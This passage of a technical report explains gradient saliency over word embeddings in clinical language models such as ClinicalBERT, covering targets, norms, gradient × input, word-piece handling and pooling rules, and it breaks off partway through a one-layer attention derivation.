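# Gradient saliency over word embeddings as an account of what clinical language models attend to

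## Clinical notes, embeddings, attention weights and gradients

Gradient saliency estimates how sensitive a neural network's output is to each part of its input. In a language model the parts are words, and each word's score is the length of the gradient of the model's output with respect to the vector that represents that word. Researchers who work with medical records use these scores to highlight words in one patient's notes, and pool them over many notes to rank a whole vocabulary. Such a ranking is not a list of what the model "attends to", because that phrase has at least two meanings and the gradient matches neither.

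In a typical case, a patient goes home after treatment for heart failure, and a physician writes a discharge summary covering diagnoses, procedures and the patient's condition on leaving. A language model reads the summary and returns a probability of 0.62 that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The doctor who has to decide on early follow-up asks which words the model relied on. They may have been "sepsis" or "volume overload", or just a section heading. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, trained an early model for this task, and most of the terms needed for this subject describe parts of that model.

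### From a note to a risk score

Software first cuts the note into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as an *embedding*, a list of numbers (768 of them here). In BERT, the general-purpose language model on which ClinicalBERT builds, that list is a sum:

$$e_i = t_i + s_i + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ depends on the token at position $i$, $p_i$ on the position, and $s_i$ on the text segment containing the token.

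A *transformer layer* takes one vector per position and returns a new one, after mixing in information from the other positions. *Attention weights* set the proportions of the mixture. Every position has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, both of length $d$, and the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

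For each $i$ the weights add up to one. Huang and colleagues' model has 12 layers with 12 attention mechanisms each, or 144 in all. For a passage of 512 tokens, the most the model accepts, that makes nearly 38 million weights, of which each token receives 73,728. Reporting a single attention weight for a word therefore requires picking a layer or taking an average.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector $h$ at a special position that stands for the whole passage and computes a raw score called a *logit*, $z = w \cdot h$, which can be any number. The function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability. A logit of 0.49 gives the doctor's 0.62.

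Now suppose that somebody nudges the embedding of "sepsis" by a tiny vector $\delta$ and leaves everything else alone. The logit moves to roughly $z + g_i \cdot \delta$, where

$$g_i = \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i}$$

is the *gradient*: 768 slopes, one for each number in the embedding. The *gradient norm* $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is the length of that list, the square root of the sum of its squares. It equals the fastest rate at which any small nudge to this one embedding could change the logit. A length is never negative, so a word that raises the risk and a word that lowers it can have the same score. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, note this loss of polarity.

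### What the notes look like

Clinical notes are long, and clinicians type little of them. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one American intensive care unit. The median note by a resident was 10,690 characters long. Residents copied 50% of their text from elsewhere in the chart and typed or dictated only 16%; templates supplied the other 34%. Of 173 notes checked by hand, 86% had at least one error in the copied text. One note contained a line, copied from two days before, reporting no new imaging, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. The proportions will differ in other hospitals and in older records. Still, a word can appear in thousands of notes because a template contains it, and that matters for any score pooled over notes.

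Length causes a second difficulty. A model that accepts 512 tokens can't take in a whole chart, so Huang and colleagues joined each patient's notes, cut them into $n$ pieces, scored each piece, and combined the highest and the mean probability:

$$P = \frac{P_{\max} + P_{\text{mean}}\, n/c}{1 + n/c}, \qquad c = 2$$

With ten pieces, the highest-scoring piece has a weight of one quarter in the final figure, and each of the others has a weight of one twelfth. A word's gradient within its own piece therefore differs considerably from its effect on the figure the doctor sees.

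Clinical notes contain many abbreviations, and many of these are ambiguous. *Training without training data* (2019) gives the example of "ra", which can mean right atrium, rheumatoid arthritis or room air. All three senses share one token embedding $t_i$, and only the later layers can use context to distinguish them. A vocabulary ranking therefore has a single entry for "ra" that covers all three senses.

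Negation is just as common. "Denies chest pain" records an absence, and *Negation's Not Solved* points out that "no wheezing" and "wheezing" mean quite different things to a clinician. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, found that 15.7% of the clinical facts in the records of 43 patients were not stated as present. A highlight on "chest pain" doesn't show whether the model has accounted for the "denies" in front of it. Highlights on numbers are also hard to interpret, because BERT's tokenizer splits a creatinine of 2.1 into "2", a full stop and "1", none of which gives the value on its own.

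### MIMIC-III, BioClinicalBERT and the usual tasks

Much of the research in this area uses records from one hospital. The MIMIC-III database, described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016), holds data from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 of their admissions between 2001 and 2012. In 11.5% of those admissions, the patient died in hospital. The curators removed names and other identifying details from the notes. Researchers can access the data after taking a course in protecting human subjects and signing an agreement. The successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations at the same hospital, according to *M3*.

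BioClinicalBERT is the model that appears most often below. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) started from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical research articles, and continued its training on the roughly two million notes in MIMIC-III. They listed as a limitation that every note came from intensive care at a single institution. Huang and colleagues published their model in the same month, and both groups used the name ClinicalBERT, so later papers that mention "ClinicalBERT" may mean either model.

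To make predictions with such a model, researchers *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little longer on notes with known outcomes. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) brings the standard MIMIC-III tasks together in one place:

- readmission for any cause within 30 days of discharge
- death during the hospital stay
- length of stay
- diagnosis coding, the assignment of codes from the International Classification of Diseases

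The outcomes are often rare. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost*, fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on readmission data in which only 6% of 52,725 examples were positive. Their model reached an AUROC of 0.70. (AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted, so a coin toss gets 0.5.)

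That result is modest, and notes may not be needed to achieve it. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) reports 0.743 without notes, using coded data such as diagnoses, laboratory results and drugs. The cohorts differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even a flawless account of which words a readmission model used would describe a fairly weak predictor. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) still uses BioClinicalBERT, compressing its embeddings from 768 numbers to 32 and feeding them into a larger system.

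### Two meanings of "the model attends to this word"

In the technical sense, a model attends to a word when the word receives a large attention weight somewhere in the network. In the everyday sense, which is surely the one the doctor has in mind, the word influences the prediction, so removing or replacing it would change the prediction.

Huang and colleagues treated attention weights as evidence of influence on the prediction. They fed their model a sentence about a patient with heart failure and sepsis, and displayed one of the 144 attention mechanisms, in which "acute" and "chronic" drew high weights from every other token. They took a high weight to mean that the interaction between two tokens was predictive of readmission, and added that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor. It may be, but the weight describes how one layer mixes its vectors, and later layers may amplify or discard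 the result. They did not delete "chronic" to see whether the risk score changed. Researchers have long disputed how closely attention weights track influence, and a later section covers that dispute.

A word's influence is how much the model's output changes when the word is removed or replaced. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "the patient has stroke" and the question of whether the patient needs a hospital bed. Replacing "stroke" with "flu" probably changes the answer, while replacing "has" with "got" does not. The influence of word $i$ is $z(x) - z(x')$, where $x$ is the original note and $x'$ is the note with the word deleted or replaced. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) uses deletion. The result depends on the choice of $x'$, so a word does not have a single influence value.

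A gradient norm measures how steeply the logit changes at the real note. By definition, it differs from an attention weight, which is a mixing proportion within one layer, because it comes from differentiating the whole network. It also differs from influence, which compares the logit for the real note with the logit for an altered one. The small changes it describes generally do not lead to another word, since a long stretch of vectors between the embeddings of "stroke" and "flu" corresponds to nothing in English. The slope at "stroke" may therefore be a good or a very poor guide to how much the logit would change if "flu" replaced it. Gholizadeh and Zhou express the general concern that "sensitivity does not necessarily imply relevance".

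In an early experiment, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested a simple recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, yet nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. Given the second clause alone, the network confidently classified it as positive. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative classification, even though its gradient was almost zero. The experiment used only one sentence and a small network, but it shows that the saliency of part of a sentence is not the same as its contribution to the prediction.

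### Faithfulness and plausibility

Highlights from any method can be judged in two separate ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. To show how much the two can differ, they invent a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights contain no information about how the model reached any answer.

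Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, studied models that predict death within 30 days of discharge from MIMIC-IV notes. They split the models' internal activity into thousands of features, had a language model label each one, and suppressed those that it consistently labelled as artefacts of formatting or de-identification. In one case, this corrected a confident false alarm while leaving the features for real clinical evidence in place, which suggests that formatting had tipped the original prediction. If so, highlighting a row of dashes would have explained the prediction better than highlighting the patient's diagnoses, even though a doctor would have found the diagnoses more convincing. No clinician checked the labels, so the details of the case deserve some caution. However, suppressing an equal number of features labelled as relevant to mortality made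 predictions worse, as one would expect if the labels were roughly right.

A doctor's approval of a word list is therefore evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later there was still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results on different tasks and models.

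### Where the method came from

Gradient saliency came to text from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) examined which pixels of a photograph mattered to a network's score for a class such as "dog". If the score were a linear function of the image $I$, $S = w \cdot I + b$, the size of the entries in $w$ would show how much each pixel mattered. A deep network isn't linear, so they used a linear approximation near the given image, with the derivative of the score with respect to the image as $w$. They also interpreted the size of the derivative as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. Each pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, and they kept the largest in absolute value.

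Li and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings in a paper released in 2015 and published in 2016. They took the absolute value of the derivative for every dimension of every word and displayed all the values, without reducing each word to one number. They thought the film sentence above showed a limitation of their method, and suggested that first derivatives may be too rough for highly nonlinear models.

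*Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) reduces the gradient for each word's embedding to a single number, its norm. Hechtlinger trained a convolutional network, which scans text a few words at a time, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and ranked the words within each review by this norm. Most of the top phrases made sense. In one review, though, "ape" scored highest, which Hechtlinger attributed to the words that followed it, "was outstanding".

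To rank the whole vocabulary, Hechtlinger used a second network, which received only a list of the words present in a review, and averaged each word's *signed* derivative over the test set. "Excellent" averaged +0.096 and "worst" −0.160. A linear classifier built from these averages agreed with the network on 99.6% of 25,000 reviews, a strong sign that the averages captured nearly everything for this network. He reported no such check for gradient norms and did not pool them across reviews. Ranking a clinical vocabulary by average gradient norm combines two procedures that he kept separate, and the 99.6% agreement does not support it.

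## Computing gradient norms and ranking a vocabulary

To rank a clinical vocabulary by gradient norm, a researcher needs a fine-tuned model, a collection of notes and seven steps:

1. Choose a *target*: one number computed from the model's output, such as the readmission logit $z$.
2. Look up the embedding of every token in a note and run the note forward through the model.
3. Work backwards from the target with the chain rule (*backpropagation*) as far as the embeddings. This gives a gradient $g_i$ of 768 numbers for each position $i$.
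4. Reduce each gradient to a single number, its norm.
5. Where the tokenizer has cut a word into pieces, combine the scores of the pieces.
6. Repeat for every note and pool each word's scores.
7. Sort the words by their pooled scores.

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes steps 1 to 4 for a sentence classifier, with the logit of the correct label as the target. It also describes a smoothed version that adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the resulting norms, so that a score depends less on the gradient at a single point.

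The method takes little compute. One forward and one backward pass yield scores for all 512 tokens of a passage, whereas deleting the tokens one at a time takes 512 further forward passes. But steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 each involve a choice, so two researchers with the same model and the same notes can get very different lists.

### Choosing the target

Suppose that the researcher differentiates the probability $p$ instead of the logit. Since $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the chain rule gives

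$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i} = p(1-p)\, g_i$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same at every position in a note, so it does not affect how words rank within that note. It does vary between notes. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so in a pooled ranking the second note gets about 1/25 of the weight of the first. The factor also shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, which matters for rare outcomes. If most patients have a predicted readmission risk of around 5%, their notes get a factor of about 0.0475, and the ranking mainly describes the minority with middling risks.

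The training loss is another possible target. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares it with the score of the top predicted class. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$ (1 if the patient came back, 0 if not), the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is $(p-y)\,g_i$. When $p = 0.99$, the factor $(p-y)$ has magnitude 0.01 if the prediction is correct and 0.99 if it's wrong, so the pooled list gives far more weight to notes that the model got wrong. That could help find errors, but it doesn't show which words the model is generally sensitive to.

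*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for models that choose among many output tokens. The paper is about tracing predictions back to training examples, but the same algebra applies here. As the probability $p$ of the correct token approaches one, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits approaches zero, but the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, does not. In a model with a single logit $z$, the log-odds is $z$ itself.

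Many classifiers instead have two logits, $z_1$ for readmission and $z_0$ for no readmission. Computing saliency from $z_1$, the obvious choice, has a flaw. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same quantity $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If $t$ depends on the input, however, it changes the gradient of each logit. Two models can therefore give identical probabilities for every note near the one in question and still produce very different saliency maps.

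For this reason, Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. A plain gradient norm is one of these methods. With two classes, the difference $z_1 - z_0$ avoids both problems. The shared quantity $t$ cancels, and because the difference equals the log-odds, its gradient has no factor that vanishes when the model is confident.

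### Targets for generative models

A generative model has a logit for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Asked whether a patient's risk is high or low, it produces a word. The natural target is again a difference, the log-odds between the two answer words:

$$S = \log\frac{p(\text{HIGH})}{p(\text{LOW})} = z_{\text{HIGH}} - z_{\text{LOW}}$$

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a target of this kind. Because a model can write each answer in more than one form, the study first sums the probabilities of the tokens in each answer family, HIGH and LOW. It takes gradients at the internal vectors of every layer rather than at the embeddings, and presents the resulting maps only as illustrations.

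Much of the saliency for a predicted word reflects grammar unless that word is compared with an alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early generative model, completes with "barking". Standard methods usually give the highest score to "from", which takes a verb in "-ing". Explaining why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and comparing "barking" with "walking" highlights "stop".

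They then tested two models on sentence pairs in which a known word determines which continuation is grammatical. Scores based on the difference between the two continuations identified that word better overall than scores for a single continuation, which did not always beat random numbers. These tests covered grammar, and a risk judgement rarely depends on one identifiable word. Still, a prompt that ends by asking for HIGH or LOW presumably raises both logits, and taking the difference removes the shared increase.

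It is harder to say how much the target matters in practice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their importance for the same output token under different targets. The Spearman correlation (1 means identical order, 0 no relation) was only 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings, and 0.47 between the log-probability and probability rankings. A plain gradient norm would have given exactly 1 for the second pair, because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ rescales all positions equally. The paper must therefore have used a different attribution method, so its figures are at best a rough guide to how much gradient-norm rankings would change.

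### L1, L2 and other ways to reduce a gradient

Two norms are common:

$$\lVert g_i \rVert_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{768} |g_{ik}|, \qquad \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{768} g_{ik}^2}$$

The L2 norm, the length defined earlier, is the fastest rate of change for a nudge of fixed length. The L1 norm is the fastest rate of change when each of the 768 numbers may move by the same small amount. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) also use it in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, then divide each word's norm by the total for the sentence.

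The choice of norm can reverse the order of two words. The gradient (3, 0) has an L1 norm and an L2 norm of 3, while (2, 2) has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 2.8. Compared with L2, L1 tends to rank words higher when their gradient is spread over many dimensions.

Gholizadeh and Zhou leave out the square root and define a word's relevance as the sum of the squared derivatives. This doesn't change the order of words within a note, but it gives more weight to occasional high values when scores are averaged across notes. A word that scores 0.2 in each of three notes has a higher average than one that scores 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. After squaring, the second word has the higher average, 0.055 against 0.04.

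One can also add or average the 768 signed derivatives, but positive and negative entries then cancel. The result measures the slope in the direction that raises all 768 numbers equally, a direction with no particular meaning for a word. Gholizadeh and Zhou consider this approach inappropriate for embeddings.

### Gradient × input

*Gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself and adds up the products:

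$$s_i = g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{768} g_{ik}\, e_{ik}$$

The result is a signed estimate of how much the logit would fall if the vector at position $i$ were replaced by zeros, assuming the slope stays constant between the two. A positive score suggests that the word's vector raises the logit. The comparison with zeros is the weak point, because an all-zero vector isn't the embedding of any real word. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that a zero embedding is not a neutral baseline for the coded records it works with.

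Because the saliency score has a sign, choosing the target takes more care. If a researcher differentiates the score of whichever class the model predicted, a positive value can point towards readmission in one note and away from it in another. Gradient norms avoid this problem in a two-class model, since reversing the target doesn't change the gradient's length.

Gradient × input remains in use for large models. *ABLE* (2026) computes it for every token of a multiple-choice question, with the log-probability of each answer option as the target, and lists among its advantages that it needs a single forward and backward pass. But the name is used for more than one formula. In *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022) multiply the gradient and embedding element by element and then take the L2 norm of the products, which discards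 the sign. For the gradient (1, −1) and the embedding (2, 2), the dot product is 0, while the L2 norm is about 2.8. In this report, gradient × input always means the dot product.

A comparison on clinical text favours the dot product over the norm. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, built artificial documents from MIMIC-III sentences. They labelled a document "septic" if it contained a non-negated infection term and at least two non-negated signs of inflammation. Because they wrote the rule, they knew which words should matter. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and checked how many of the relevant words were among the highest-scoring.

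| Network (hidden units, embedding size) | Squared L2 | Signed sum | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 23.7% | 21.5% | 35.4% |
| 50, 100 | 38.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| 50, 50 | 26.5% | 25.1% | 36.1% |

Sushil and colleagues ranked the words by absolute score, so the dot product's advantage must come from including the embedding, not from its sign. The percentages are low partly because the list of relevant words was too broad. For "no signs of infection", it included "signs" and "of", which the network didn't need. A network may also have used cues outside the list. The networks were small LSTMs, so the ranking of the three methods may not hold for a transformer.

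### From word pieces to words

BioClinicalBERT inherits a vocabulary made from general text, so its tokenizer tends to cut long medical terms into several pieces. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) scores such terms by adding the Shapley values of their pieces. This is legitimate because Shapley values divide a model's output among the tokens, so that the shares add up to the whole. Gradient norms don't divide the output this way, and adding them inflates the scores of long words.

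Suppose "thrombocytopenia" consists of five pieces, each with a gradient norm of 0.1, and "sepsis" is one token with a norm of 0.3. The sum ranks "thrombocytopenia" first, at 0.5. The maximum and the mean both give it 0.1, well below "sepsis". A fourth option is to concatenate the five gradients and take the L2 norm, $\sqrt{5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.22$. This extends the single-token definition most directly, because it is the fastest rate at which a small change to the embeddings of all the word's pieces could change the logit. It still grows with the number of pieces, though more slowly than the sum.

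Leaving word pieces separate is worse for a vocabulary ranking, because a fragment shared by many unrelated drug names or diagnoses gets a single entry.

### One position or a whole row of the embedding table

A model stores its token embeddings in a table with one row for each entry in its vocabulary. If "mg" appears three times in a note, the model copies the same row to three positions. There are then two gradients that a researcher might call "the gradient for mg". One belongs to a single position, and there are three of these. The other belongs to the row, and as Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, note, it is the sum of the gradients at all the positions where the word occurs:

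$$G_v = \sum_{i:\, x_i = v} g_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $v$ is the vocabulary entry. The norm of $G_v$ is usually less than the sum of the separate gradients' norms. Gradients accumulate when they point the same way and cancel when they point in opposite directions, as they might for "pain" in "denies chest pain" and "reports back pain". A word can therefore have a row norm near zero even though the model is sensitive to it in both places.

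It is easy to compute the row gradient by accident when you want a gradient for each position. In PyTorch, a programming library, backpropagation stores the row gradient with the embedding table, summed over all the notes processed together. To get a gradient for each position, the programmer has to keep the gradients of the looked-up vectors. Many generative models also use the embedding table as their output layer, so if the target is a log-probability, even words that don't appear in the note have a row gradient.

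Yeh and colleagues used row gradients to find the training examples that influenced a prediction. In a variant for long texts, they kept only the ten positions with the largest gradient norms. This saved memory and kept unimportant words from dominating just because they appeared often.

### A model for which the ranking is empty

A very simple model shows how repetition can produce a ranking by itself. It averages the embeddings of the $n$ tokens in a note and takes the dot product with a fixed vector $w$ of length 1:

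$$z = w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{w}{n}$$

The gradient is the same at every position and does not depend on the words. In a note of ten tokens where "mg" appears three times and "sepsis" once, each position has a gradient norm of 0.1. The row for "mg" has a norm of 0.3 and the row for "sepsis" has 0.1, so "mg" ranks first only because it occurs more often. Dividing by the number of occurrences removes this bias, but every word in the note then scores 0.1, regardless of its meaning or how much the model relies on it, so the scores no longer rank the words.

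The model may still rely heavily on "sepsis". If $w \cdot e$ is 4 for "sepsis" and 0.1 for "mg", replacing the vector for "sepsis" with zeros lowers the logit by 0.4, and zeroing all three occurrences of "mg" lowers it by 0.03. Gradient × input gives exactly these values because the slope of a linear model is constant.

Each token's norm is $1/n$ in a text of $n$ tokens, so words averaged over many notes differ only because the texts they appear in differ in length. A word found only in 100-token radiology reports averages 0.01, and one found only in 500-token passages averages 0.002. A reader who saw radiology terms at the top of such a list might well mistake them for clinical insight.

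Some real systems average embeddings. In their case study, Gholizadeh and Zhou fed the average embedding of each customer review to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. BioClinicalBERT is much more complicated, and its gradients vary from one position to the next in ways that may well reflect what the words mean in context. The averaging example shows only that a pooled norm need not contain information about the words. Before interpreting a ranking, it is sensible to check how closely it follows word counts and note lengths.

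### Training pulls the other way

In the averaging model, frequent words gain from repetition, but training can have the opposite effect. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) sought a way to make public text useless for training language models, so they studied which words affect learning most. They trained an LSTM to classify sentiment on a mixture of Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, using 256-dimensional embeddings, a hidden layer of 32 units and a batch size of 16. After each of ten epochs (passes through the data), they stored the gradient for every input token. When they grouped the tokens by frequency, the aggregated gradient fell as frequency rose.

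Each word's score is the norm of the sum of its gradient vectors over all its occurrences and all epochs. A frequent word's sum includes many more vectors than a rare word's but still has a smaller norm, so the vectors must largely cancel.

Java and colleagues use information theory to explain the result, assuming that a word's gradient is proportional to $-\log(f/N)$, where $f$ is the word's count and $N$ the number of tokens in the data. They conclude that the gradient approaches zero as the word becomes very frequent. The argument doesn't work, because $-\log(f/N)$ approaches zero only if the word makes up nearly the whole corpus, a case they exclude. A simpler explanation is that training stops making progress when the loss gradients for each row of the embedding table add up to roughly zero over the data. A frequent word's row is updated in almost every batch and probably reaches that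 balance early, while a rare word's row may never reach it.

That explanation also limits what the finding means for saliency. Java and colleagues measured gradients of the training loss, and training pushes the sum of those gradients towards zero but does not do the same for gradients of the logit. A word's loss gradients can therefore cancel over the training notes even if its logit gradient is large in every note. So we shouldn't expect all saliency rankings to put rare words first, or all of them to put frequent words first. The direction of the bias depends on the target, on whether the vectors are added before or after taking norms, and on the pooling rule.

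### Pooling rules

Each word now has one score per occurrence, and step 6 combines these into a single number. Invented figures for three words in 1,000 notes show how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining them. The last column gives the number of notes in which a word is among the ten highest-scoring words.

| Word | Occurrences | Mean | Sum | Maximum | Top-10 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
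| mg | 5,000 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.15 | 50 |
| sepsis | 200 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.30 | 120 |
| brucellosis | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The four rules give four different orders. The sum puts "mg" first and "brucellosis" last, and the mean does the reverse. The maximum and the top-10 count both put "sepsis" first but rank the other two differently.

The mean is unreliable for rare words because it averages over so few occurrences. If a word's scores typically vary by 0.05 around their true average, the mean of 200 occurrences is off by about 0.004, while the mean of one is off by about 0.05. A clinical vocabulary contains thousands of misspellings, surnames and uncommon drugs, and some of them will have high scores by chance. The sum ranks these words low, but puts units and function words at the top. The maximum also favours frequent words, because a word with 5,000 occurrences has more chances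 at an extreme value than a rarer word with the same distribution of scores. The maximum also depends entirely on one note, which may not have been read by anyone.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found these biases in real data using the Anchor method rather than gradients. Anchor marks an occurrence of a word as important if the model's decision usually stays the same when that word is kept and the rest of the text is changed at random. For a model that detects spam among Amazon reviews of toys, ranking by the average put "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" at the top of the list for genuine reviews. Ranking by the number of important occurrences, which is equivalent to summing, put "not", "but", "it" and "the" at the top.

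They then removed the top words from the reviews and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Ranking by the average did worst, while ranking by counts did about as well as a rule they devised, which compares a word's share of all the important occurrences with its share of the unimportant ones. On tweets about the coronavirus, that rule moved "corona" from the top 20 to around 750th place, which makes sense because the word appeared in nearly every tweet. They limited the experiments to texts of at most 200 characters because they found fewer important words in longer ones. The intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues measured were typically more than 50 times as long, so the ranking methods may compare differently on those notes.

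Most remedies for rare words set a minimum count. Mor and colleagues excluded words with fewer than five occurrences and lost almost no quality. *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from coded health records, keeps only tokens found in at least 1% of patients in each group it compares. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks* averages over all patients, then adjusts the scores of infrequent tokens with a formula based on a chosen minimum count. One of the clinical studies described later divides by word count. A threshold removes misspellings that score high by chance, but it also removes rare diseases, some of which may strongly affect a prediction when they occur. Switching from gradients to word substitution doesn't avoid the problem, because that method has its own frequency bias.

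Top-k counting limits the effect of a single extreme score, because a word gains at most one count per note. The chapter on clinical notes in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the ten words with the highest integrated gradients in every note and counts how often each word appears among them. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Some of the high-scoring tokens were clinically meaningful, some were unclear, and some were section headers or ordinary words such as "year", "old" and "with". A word that appears in every note has the most chances to be counted, so a high count can still reflect frequency. Dividing by the number of notes that contain the word corrects for this but brings back the problem with rare words. The cut-off is also stricter in longer notes, since ten words are a fifth of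 a 50-word note and a tiny part of a long discharge summary.

### Making notes comparable before pooling

Raw gradient norms differ in scale from note to note. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) correct for this in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* before combining scores across texts. They compute L2 gradient norms for a BERT classifier, take the maximum over a word's occurrences within each text, keep the five highest-scoring words, and rescale the scores so that each text's score vector has length 1. Huang, Zhu and colleagues divide by the total for a similar purpose.

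Either correction removes the factor $p(1-p)$, because the factor multiplies every score in a note and cancels in the division. With a two-class model, the choice between logit and probability then no longer affects the pooled ranking. However, the shares in a note add up to one, so a word's average share is 1/50 in a note of 50 words and 1/500 in a note of 500, and words from short notes move up the list. A note in which the model is barely sensitive to any word also counts as much as one in which a single word could reverse the prediction.

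Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews that the model had classified as negative and grouped them by their highest-scoring words, rather than merging all the words into one list. The largest group, 71% of the reviews, had "terrible", "horrible" and "boring" at the top. A group of just 5% had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Nearly all the reviews in this smaller group contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the sentiment directly, though only about half of the 245 reviews with ratings were in the group. A single list for all 2,500 reviews could easily have hidden this pattern below dozens of negative adjectives. In clinical notes, a single list might hide a template used by one ward in the same way.

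If a sentence about sepsis is copied into 30 daily notes, a ranking pooled over notes counts "sepsis" 30 times for one patient. *BiPETE* averages a token's repeated scores within each patient before comparing patients. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), which looks for patients who may have undiagnosed HIV, takes the square root of each patient's word scores so that a few extreme documents do not dominate the average. Its scores come from attention weights, but taking the square root also works for gradient norms.

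For a long chart split into passages, a researcher also has to choose between taking the gradient of the final risk and scoring each passage separately. ClinicalBERT's rule for combining passages gives extra weight to the passage with the highest probability, and the gradient of the final risk includes that weighting. Scoring passages separately and pooling the results equally omits it.

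## What mathematical analysis shows about gradient norms

Any weakness in the gradient norms for single notes carries over to the pooled ranking. In the averaging model, the norms contained no information about the words. Attention makes the norms differ from word to word, and a short calculation shows exactly why for a model with one attention layer.

### One attention layer

Take a model that computes its logit from $n$ word embeddings in a single step:

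$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad v_i = w \cdot e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot e_i)}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot e_m)}$$

The vectors $w$ and $q$ are fixed after training. The number $v_i$ is the logit the model would return if word $i$ got all the attention, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight word $i$ actually gets. The logit is therefore the average of the $v_i$, weighted by the $\alpha_i$.

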